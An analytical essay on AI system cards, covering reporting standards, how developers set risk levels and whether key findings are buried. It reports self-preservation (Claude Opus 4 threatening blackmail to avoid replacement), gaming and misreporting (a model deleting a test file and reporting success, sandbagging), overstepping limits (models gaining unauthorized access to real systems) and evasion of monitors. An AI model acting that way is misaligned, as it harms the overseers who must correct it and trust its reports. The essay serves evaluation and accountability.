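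Information counts only if it appears in the card itself, so a developer can't rely on a benchmark's original paper to explain a test. A developer may withhold sensitive details, but it gets credit for them only if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the card.

STREAM grades only how well a card reports a test, so a card could get full marks for a badly designed test if it described the test well enough for readers to see its flaws.

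Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some or all of the required information, but no single test came close to 16. The best-reported test in the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and the best-reported test in the Claude report met 11 of 23. So each company could improve a good deal by copying what the others already did.

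One of their cases shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The equal scores in OpenAI's card may have meant only that the easier version could no longer distinguish the two models.

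Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test, but it gives readers a much better idea of the model's abilities than a comparison with an older Gemini.

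None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The lack of sample questions is a particular problem with private tests. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as covering knowledge of biological weapons and steps in making them, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

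### One result from 2026

The virus protocol trial in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card is a useful result to try the checklist on. STREAM's first version covers benchmarks, not trials with people, but McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its requirements to matter for both. The grades below are based on an informal reading of the checklist's wording. "At least partly" means the card gives the minimum.

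| Question | What the card gives | Grade | Full credit also requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What was the task, and how did graders score it? | A written protocol, checked for 18 possible failures | Met | |
| Who took part? | 12 biologists using Mythos Preview and 10 using Opus 4.6, with doctorates but no weapons background | At least partly | How Anthropic recruited them |
| Under what conditions? | 16 hours, with help from the model | At least partly | Incentives, and the time people really spent |
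| What was the result? | Averages of 4.3 and 6.6 failures | At least partly | The reason for choosing the average |
| What score would matter? | Fewer than 1.8 failures counts as notable | At least partly | What that score would prove, and whether Anthropic chose it beforehand |
| What did the developer conclude, and from what? | The model is below CB-2, mostly because of the trials and expert grades | Met | |
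| What would have changed the conclusion? | A top grade from a third of the experts in a separate exercise | At least partly | Whether Anthropic registered this in advance |
| Where was the developer unsure? | Whether the model had reached CB-1, so Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway | Met | |

The row on what would have changed the conclusion is the clearest improvement on 2025, since Reed and colleagues found no such information in any of the three reports they examined.

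The choice of statistic matters in the row on results. McCaslin and colleagues expect the best score to be as informative as the average in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can do serious harm. Readers can't tell from an average of 4.3 failures how close the best protocol came to having none, so Mowshowitz had to estimate how often a protocol would have no failures.

The card's cybersecurity section is a better example of a missing item. It omits the number of new vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found, because Anthropic put that figure in a separate technical post. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to cybersecurity. Under STREAM's rule, the card would get no credit for the figure in the post.

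The cyber part also compares the model mostly with earlier Claude models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model only has to look acceptable next to the last one, models can become dangerous without any single step seeming large.

### Who did the testing

STREAM includes little about the testers' independence. *Audit Cards* proposes an audit card mainly on that subject, either as a separate document or as a section of a system card. The developer or outside tester would record who the testers are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each item, they would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits.

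In the part on what they tested, testers state when their results would stop applying, for example once the developer has trained the model much further or given it new tools. This would help readers of Anthropic's cards, where some results come from earlier versions of the model.

The proposal's scoring gives credit for admitting a weakness, so a report can get the full two points for review by stating that nobody reviewed the tests and explaining why. Even so, 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 described the tests much better than the circumstances that might have biased them. They averaged 1.25 out of 2 on what the testers had examined, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how developers chose and paid the testers.

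SecureBio, an outside tester, follows AEF-1, a standard that covers part of this and that it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters and discloses which versions it was able to test.

### A traceable record for every score

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *EVALUATION CARDS* that forms and checklists have spread slowly because they make developers re-enter the same information. Their system instead collects published results automatically and joins them to descriptions of the models and benchmarks.

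Every score has a label with up to five levels. The label for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", for example, shows that it is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as reported in a collection by the company Artificial Analysis. A reader can then see that another model's "MATH" score comes from different questions.

The system marks each result for four things:

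- whether it comes with the settings needed to repeat the test
- how complete the documentation is
- whether the developer or someone else reported it
- whether it is comparable with other results for the same test

This proposal addresses the lack of a defined reader by giving researchers and policy readers different views of the same record. It also makes omissions visible by showing an empty cell where a developer did not publish a score, and never filling it with an estimate, according to the EvalEval Coalition's project website, *Evaluation Cards*.

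Ghosh and colleagues applied the system to 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results. They found that 96.5% of cases lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. That figure comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the data, but it is a good reason not to rely on one developer's number.

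This method works best for benchmarks, which produce scores that software can collect. Much of the evidence in a long system card is not a score but something such as expert judgement, a transcript or a reading of the model's internals. Evaluation Cards could make the capabilities sections of system cards much easier to compare, but would help less with the alignment assessments.

### Hazards and safeguards

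Another proposal, *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), arranges the document by what could go wrong. Its Hazard-Aware System Card includes a log of possible harms, which the developer finds through red teaming and similar exercises before release. Each entry lists the probability of the harm for a given input and the safeguards against it.

The DALL·E 2 card is a simple case to rewrite this way. The hazard would be a violent picture, and the input would be a disguised request, such as the one for ketchup. The developer would then have to state how likely such a request is to get past the filter, which the 2022 accounts of the card do not include.

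Testers can measure a probability fairly easily when they can repeat a request thousands of times. It is much harder to measure the probability of a rare event, such as a model's help leading to a biological attack. For such an event, a number in that column could make a guess look like a measurement unless the developer explained where the number came from.

A company can also offer the same model with different safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends reporting safeguards for each major way in which a company offers the model. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. The paper also recommends reporting how often safeguards block harmless requests, so that readers can see how much they limit legitimate use.

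### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a stated risk is acceptable. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A system card may report the same evidence without explaining how the results fit together.

For Mythos Preview, the main claim might be that the model would not give a well-equipped group the kind of help that defines CB-2. The supporting claims would be that experts had tried seriously to get such help, that the help they got fell short, and that the model had not deliberately held back. The expert grades and the virus trial support the second of these. Any argument for the third would have to account for the model's poor result on the DNA screening test. The system card reports that result far from its pages on sandbagging, and a safety case would make it much harder to leave the two unconnected.

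McCaslin and colleagues call safety cases an excellent example of how to tie evidence to a conclusion, but say they go into much more detail than a model report needs. A safety case could therefore be longer than the card it replaced. Unlike a plain list of results, it also argues for a conclusion the developer wants to reach, so the developer may look harder for supporting evidence than for objections. An independent reviewer would need to challenge the argument, including the choice of what counts as an acceptable risk.

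### From system cards to trading cards

Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards, which totaled about 476,000 words, along with release pages and evaluation reports. They then tried to fit the most useful parts of each release onto something the size of a Pokémon card.

Free Systems' *Model Cards* is a set of 28 trading cards for models from nine developers. The card for GPT-6 Astra replaces a document of about 28,000 words. It lists the model's strengths as reasoning, mathematics and agentic work, and gives its scores on named tests. It also keeps the finding that the model left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. Readers can compare two models side by side, which is difficult with the original documents.

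The short form loses details that readers need to interpret a score, such as the 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the model has to learn unfamiliar games. On the day of Astra's release, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 99.9% with supporting software that included features designed by OpenAI, but 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the fairer basis for comparing models. The trading card's main score is the higher one, so someone who compares it with another model's standard score would greatly overestimate the difference.

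Campsie and colleagues themselves complain that developers test models under different conditions, and a single number on a small card can't solve this. The trading cards help readers find which models and tests to look at, but anyone making a decision still needs the longer document.

### Objections to a fixed form

A standard form may go out of date. Anthropic relied mostly on experts and human trials for its CB-2 verdict on Mythos Preview. STREAM's first version does not fully cover either method, although it came out only eight months before the card. STREAM anticipates revisions and includes some early advice on human trials. But frequent changes to the form would make it harder to compare new cards with old ones.

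A company can also answer every question on a checklist without telling readers much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for specific facts. For example, they ask whether someone independently checked a test's answer key, rather than how the developer made the test. They clarified the wording after five people tried a late draft on two real reports. Grading still involves judgement, and Reed and colleagues had to settle a few disagreements by majority vote.

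Filling in the form takes work too. STREAM has 14 to 18 questions for each test, depending on the format, and five about the overall conclusion. A card with ten biology tests would need at least 145 answers, though some could serve for several tests. STREAM argues that testers should already know most of this, that many answers take only a few sentences, and that its three-page template could save time. These claims need evidence. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal, calls for studies of how much effort reporting takes and how well readers understand the result.

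Companies may also refuse to publish some of the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, puts high-level findings and study limitations in the public tier of its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It would normally share fully specified threat models and in-depth methods only within trusted networks. STREAM calls for much of this material to be public. It also provides for outside confirmation, which narrows the disagreement but requires readers to trust the outside body.

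A standard form may crowd out unusual findings, and this is the objection the proposals address least well. No question in STREAM would have prompted Anthropic to disclose that Fable 5 secretly gave weaker help with AI development, or that Mythos Preview had deleted a test file and reported success. A company in a hurry might fill in the form and stop there. STREAM includes questions about uncertainties and disagreements, and Ghosh and colleagues let developers leave fields blank, but neither proposal gives developers a reason to report unexpected findings. It would probably be better to use a standard form for tests that recur from card to card and open sections for everything else.

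Developers have taken part in this work. Staff at frontier companies were among the 23 experts who commented on STREAM, and Reed and colleagues sent their grades to the three companies' safety teams before finishing the paper. But being consulted doesn't commit a company to using the standard. The thresholds in the Mythos Preview card aren't good evidence of STREAM's influence either, because Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests in the Claude 4 card before STREAM existed.

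## Whether the risk levels at the front reflect the evidence behind them

Developers have to reduce dozens of test results to a few risk levels, such as "High" or "CB-1". These usually appear near the front of the card, and a hurried reader may remember nothing else. Most of the levels in Anthropic's 2026 cards look defensible. Even Mowshowitz, who distrusts how the company arrives at them, usually agrees with the result. However, two models can have the same level based on very different evidence, and in one case Anthropic gave a different answer in another document a day later.

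### What the levels mean

The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out OpenAI's first risk scale, which had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI's 2024 cards showed the results as a colored scorecard. GPT-4o, for example, was rated Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below with safeguards in place.

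In 2025 OpenAI cut the scale to two levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards before release for models that reach High. For models that reach Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them.

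For models rated High in biology, OpenAI requires security controls and, when outsiders use the model, protection against misuse. For those rated High in AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes this difference and notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating.

The shorter scale gives readers less information, because a model just short of High and a harmless one now both count as "not High". A reviewer in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* regretted the loss of the Low and Medium levels, which had helped people compare models, and of the clear chart that went with them.

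Anthropic used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) until early 2026. The term originally covered both models and safeguards, but from October 2024 it meant only a set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes these as technical and operational measures. ASL-3, for instance, included security controls against theft of the model and classifiers that screen for weapons requests. When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the matching safeguards.

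Anthropic replaced its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February, according to its announcement (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company had found it too rigid to list the exact controls future models would need. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for protections it already has. Its system cards now report findings on whether a model meets thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, and they rate the remaining risk with terms such as "low".

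Google DeepMind's main risk level is the Critical Capability Level, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds mitigations. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these apply when a risk has become significant but is still below the Critical level.

| Level | Meaning | What it triggers |
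| --- | --- | --- |
| High (OpenAI) | Could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or stronger |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Could stand in for rare experts in making new weapons | The same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
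| Automated R&D (Anthropic) | Could replace all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, close logging of AI development, outside review of risk reports |
| Tracked (Google) | Significant risk below the Critical level | Assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk |
| Critical (Google) | Could cause severe harm without mitigations | The strictest governance and mitigation |

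Anthropic's triggers commit it to less than they may appear to. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry respond to CB-2 with security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. But it doesn't commit to doing this alone, because it thinks that if a careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace.

### From test results to a level

Anthropic starts by testing the underlying model without its added safeguards. Specialists then judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If they can't rule it out, the company may apply the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025 on this basis, because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed it.

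The next step is review, most of it inside the company. Anthropic's specialists draft each risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, then receive the report, but they have to approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already create. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls risk reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

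A risk level can describe a model before or after safeguards, and readers need to know which. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 describe what the model can do before safeguards. Google's process also assesses "inherent" risk before mitigation, according to the contents list of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. A rating such as "low" usually describes the risk that remains after safeguards. For example, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged the remaining risk from known weapons "low but not negligible".

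The second kind of rating, unlike a finding such as CB-1, is accurate only if the safeguards are running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. It then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web put the number of chats affected in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

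### The weapons findings for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, as crossing the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, as it did most other recent Claude models. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), which summarizes its system cards, the company found Opus 5.5 broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as crossing CB-1, so it treated Opus 5.5 the same way.

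Anthropic therefore carries a precaution over to each new model. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model had passed CB-1. But in the card's executive summary, it states that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. It adds there that it holds its weapons judgement "with some uncertainty", but a reader could easily mistake a cautious assumption for a finding.

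Precaution makes sense when choosing safeguards, since wrongly assuming that a model is harmless could do far more harm than some unnecessary refusals. A system card could easily state separately what the tests established and what the company assumed.

To reach CB-2, a model must let a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The resulting weapon must also be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's expert testers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that people without the right expertise missed.

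The Mythos 5.2 card has figures for a similar exercise, which Mowshowitz quotes in his review. People had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios. One involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths.

| Measure | Result | Supports CB-2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 | Yes |
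| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| Highest feasibility score of any report so far | 3 out of 10 | No |
| The model's scientific judgement | Frequent subtle failures, such as overrating the novelty of small changes | No |

Assuming eight-hour working days, the model helped people do in two days what would otherwise have taken 15. But a plan is dangerous only if it would work, and the graders thought even the best plans were unlikely to. The feasibility scores and the errors are better evidence than the speed results on whether the model can replace a rare expert. Anthropic concluded that it can't yet, and Mowshowitz agreed.

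Mowshowitz objected that nobody outside Anthropic knows what number would have changed the company's conclusion. A feasibility score of 3 is far below 10, but Anthropic might consider 5 or 6 high enough to change it. The graders' estimate of the time saved nearly doubled in about two months. Mowshowitz doubts that this method will catch a dangerous model before its release.

The levels also don't show how thoroughly Anthropic tested a model or how strong its safeguards are. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are all at CB-1 and below CB-2. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, with automated tests only and used no human experts or participants, because the model was well behind the frontier. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than Sonnet 5.5, and they also restrict some legitimate biology research. Anthropic gives sensible reasons for each choice.

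### Tests that no longer settle the level

The tests provide less evidence about risk as models come to answer nearly everything correctly. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this in February, when it decided that Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research. It wrote that ruling out this ability now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To compensate in part, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developer.

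Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections, but he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the process was "breaking down". By Mythos 5.2 he called the marginal assessments "a function of vibes", though he said they mostly led to good decisions. A post on rud.is described a similar change in the August risk report, in which Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research but with less conviction, because its best tests had saturated.

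When a risk level rests on judgement, a developer can easily explain away a strong result. Anthropic has often listed a model's blunders as evidence that it can't replace researchers. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz cited a $10,000, 24-hour study in which the model sat idle for eight hours. He argued that a capable user would have stepped in or given better instructions, and that a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure what such a user could get from the model. His objection to the example is fair, though a model that needs supervision hasn't fully replaced a researcher.

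Critics want developers to name in advance the results that would raise a risk level. Anthropic used to specify some of its tests beforehand but stopped in October 2024. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

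That is a good reason not to commit to one test for years, but a weaker reason not to publish a threshold for a test that Anthropic will run next month. The company sometimes does publish one. It expects a model able to replace its researchers to score about 85% on an internal test of engineering problems that its staff had solved. Readers can therefore see that Opus 5.5, which scored 55.8%, was about 29 points below that level.

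A developer can name the score that would indicate a higher risk level and still discount a result that reaches it. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reported a test of whether a version of the model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, a higher level in its grading of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being persuaded were simulated. Both are real weaknesses, but Anthropic knew before it ran the test that the people were simulated, and it could have said then that a high score would not count.

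### A disputed finding on AI research

The sharpest dispute over a recent level concerns Mythos 5.2 and the automated R&D threshold. A model can meet this threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times their cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling is a demanding standard because it means two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

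In the card, Anthropic stated that its own use of the model did not speed up progress by a factor of two. Mowshowitz cites a point estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the calculation was repeated 100 times, 32 results were 2 or higher. Days earlier, METR had estimated the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic at about 1.9.

On these figures, the threshold had probably not been crossed, but nobody could rule it out. Anthropic had treated the same kind of doubt very differently for CB-1, by assuming that the model had the capability. The consequences also differ, because ASL-3 safeguards were already in place, while a finding that the AI research threshold had been crossed would bring new duties. If Anthropic also had clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors, its policy would require it to delay development until it could make a strong case that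 catastrophic risk was contained.

One day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It said there that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the card's claim was about a current model and the threshold also covers expected progress. But anyone who read only the card would have had the wrong idea about whether the company had met the threshold.

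### Thresholds that change between cards

Risk levels are harder to compare over time when their definitions change. Anthropic revised a threshold three times between April and July 2026, each time shortly before publishing a new system card.

| Policy version | In force from | Change | Next card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 | 2 April | "Doubling" means faster overall AI progress, not more productive researchers | Mythos Preview, 7 April |
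| 3.3 | 26 May | CB-2 depends on whether the model can stand in for rare experts | Opus 4.8, 28 May |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI | Opus 5, 24 July |

Anthropic was releasing models so often that almost any revision date would have been close to a system card, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. Whether a revision made the threshold harder to cross matters more than when it was made.

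Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy ruled out the stricter reading of an unclear sentence, which counted a doubling of researchers' productivity rather than of progress itself. That reading would have triggered the threshold sooner, because researchers can become twice as productive without progress doubling. Anthropic called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

Version 3.3 changed more. In April, a model reached CB-2 if it gave significant help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must replace scarce expertise rather than just help, but the weapons need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. A model could therefore cross either version of the threshold without crossing the other. The difference matters because people in the Mythos 5.2 exercise reported a great deal of help from a model that still couldn't replace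 an expert.

Anthropic wrote that the new version more closely follows the threat it is worried about. Two days later, in the Opus 4.8 card, it treated the change as a clarification. That understates the change, because a CB-2 finding from April doesn't mean quite the same thing as one from June.

Anthropic made the July change after considering a case in which AI tools sped up research while other factors slowed it down. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant, because the trend might continue. This fits the stated aim of detecting a runaway acceleration, but it also means that a developer could come to depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize".

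A reader who sees only "below CB-2" on two cards can't tell that the definition changed between them. The company publishes its old policies and a list of changes, so a determined reader can trace the revisions, but a line beside the finding with the policy version and the date of its last revision would show that the definition may have changed. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but it worries that other developers will use the February policy rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

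### From "very low" to "low"

For misalignment, Anthropic rates the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm by acting in ways the company did not intend. It rated this risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" for Opus 4.8, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, and used nearly the same words for Opus 5 in July. The rating had stayed at "very low" even though Anthropic thought the risk had risen, so readers could learn of the increase only from the words that followed.

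*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review by one reader, had already questioned the rating. It praises the card for being honest about its limits but argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant. In several places, a reassuring conclusion relied on a test or comparison that Anthropic's own findings had put in doubt. The review does not claim that the model was unsafe.

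Anthropic raised its risk estimate to "low" in its 14 August risk report, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The 1 September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was the first to carry the new rating.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that made Anthropic less certain of its rating. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after an outside testing environment, set up wrongly, gave them internet access. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. In all these cases, the models were running without their cyber safeguards.

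Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, according to The Next Web. It raised the rating because it had become less sure of those arguments, and the decision seems right. The safety case depends partly on the company's ability to predict how its models behave, and the incidents were evidence against that ability even if none came close to a catastrophe.

Readers could learn little about Mythos 5.1 from the change in rating. In Anthropic's automated audit, it behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, whose risk had been rated "very low". Someone comparing the July and September cards could wrongly conclude that Mythos 5.1 caused the higher rating.

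"Low" also covers a wide range. Anthropic tested whether its models could complete a hidden harmful task without an automated monitor noticing. On one test, when the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time, yet both are rated "low". Both models almost always failed when the monitor could read their reasoning, as Anthropic's monitors normally can, which supports giving them the same rating. But the policy doesn't assign a probability to "low" or "very low", so outsiders can't tell how large the August increase was.

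### Comparing levels from different developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks and identifies capability thresholds as a shared element. But each developer defines its own thresholds, and the definitions can differ widely even for the same risk.

OpenAI's High level for AI research requires an effect like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold that low, so Anthropic could correctly report that a model had crossed no AI research threshold even if the model met OpenAI's High level.

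The cybersecurity ratings are just as confusing. In November 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 models Critical, while Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Tier 2, which would require it to run cyber operations entirely on its own, invent new methods of attack and adapt to stay inside a network. OpenAI may have built stronger models, set a lower threshold or been more cautious about a close case, so the ratings don't establish that its models are more dangerous.

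Developers also assess different risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies, while Anthropic and Google still assess manipulation. A missing risk level may mean that the developer found no danger, did not look, or reports the subject elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for European law, notes that even the company's own two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

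A test that several developers use is a better starting point for comparing models. ExploitGym, for example, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped build it. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of its 869 tasks, some of which may be impossible. If another developer's model were given the same tasks, similar tools and a similar number of attempts, the two scores would show much more about which model is the better attacker than the labels "Critical" and "below Tier 2".

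## Whether readers can find the results that matter

Even sympathetic readers have described important findings as "buried" in system cards. They may mean that a finding comes late in the document, is missing from the opening summary, or took outsiders a long time to notice. The table covers these three points for five findings in Anthropic's cards that journalists or other readers picked out as important.

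| Finding | Place in the card | In the summary at the front? | How soon outsiders wrote about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 resorts to blackmail in a test (May 2025) | Page 23, in full on page 27 | No | The next day |
| An example of deception by Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About pages 75 to 80 | No | The same day |
| Rare reckless actions by Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Pages 10 and 15, in full from page 54 | No | Within two days |
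| A "most concerning" trend in the training of Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Executive summary | Yes | The same day |
| A hidden limit on Fable 5's help with AI development (June 2026) | Pages 13 and 14 | No | Within an hour of the card's appearance on a forum |

The two-day figure for Mythos Preview is the date of 80,000 Hours' podcast about the documents, and other people may have been quicker.

Four of the five findings were missing from the summary, yet outsiders wrote about all of them almost immediately. Leaving a finding out of the summary doesn't keep it secret. But these are all findings that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many others have gone unnoticed.

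### The blackmail test

In this test, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of attempts even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values.

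Anthropic left the blackmail test out of the abstract on page 2 and the introduction. But the contents list on page 3 includes the heading "Opportunistic blackmail", so anyone who skimmed the contents would have seen it.

*Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (Axios, 2025) and *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) covered the blackmail test the day after the model's release. Both mentioned the affair, which is on page 27 but not in Anthropic's summary of the alignment assessment. Quartz quoted from both the summary and page 27. The journalists may have relied on each other, but at least one person had read beyond the summary. Three articles are too few to show how much of the coverage relied on the summary alone.

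In the summary on page 23, Anthropic wrote that extreme actions such as blackmail were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model. The 84% figure for blackmail comes four pages later. Both can be true, because Anthropic designed the test so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. But someone who saw only the summary or only the percentage might misjudge how often the model resorts to blackmail.

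Apollo Research's test results for an early version of Opus 4, on pages 30 and 31, were easier to miss. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic's alignment summary, on pages 22 to 25, doesn't mention this advice. Its first finding is that no version Anthropic tested showed significant signs of systematic deception. The heading above Apollo's results, "External scenario evaluations", doesn't indicate what Apollo found either.

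Anthropic explained that the early version had followed harmful instructions too readily, a problem the company later reduced, and that Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of the tests. The explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic should have put Apollo's advice in the summary, next to the reassuring finding that it qualifies.

### Findings near the front that readers still called buried

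Fortune (2026) described Fable 5's hidden safeguard as "buried in a 319-page safety document". In the copy Anthropic revised in June, the introduction starts on page 12 and the passage is on pages 13 and 14, so anyone who read the card from the beginning would have reached it within minutes.

However, Anthropic left the safeguard out of the executive summary, and the heading above the passage was only "Novel safeguards". According to the launch text, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. This gave readers no reason to expect that some sessions without a fallback would get deliberately weaker help.

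Outsiders found the passage anyway. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quoted it 52 minutes after someone had posted Anthropic's card there. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) quoted more of the passage the next day and credited Jonathon Ready with highlighting it. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported on the backlash from researchers and developers.

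The story became less accurate as it spread. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported that the documentation had not disclosed the hidden restriction. Clubic's *Anthropic s'excuse* (2026) correctly said that the system card disclosed it, and added that nobody reads system cards. But Clubic described the restriction as a filter against distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. In the original passage, Anthropic had listed distillation among the subjects with visible safeguards.

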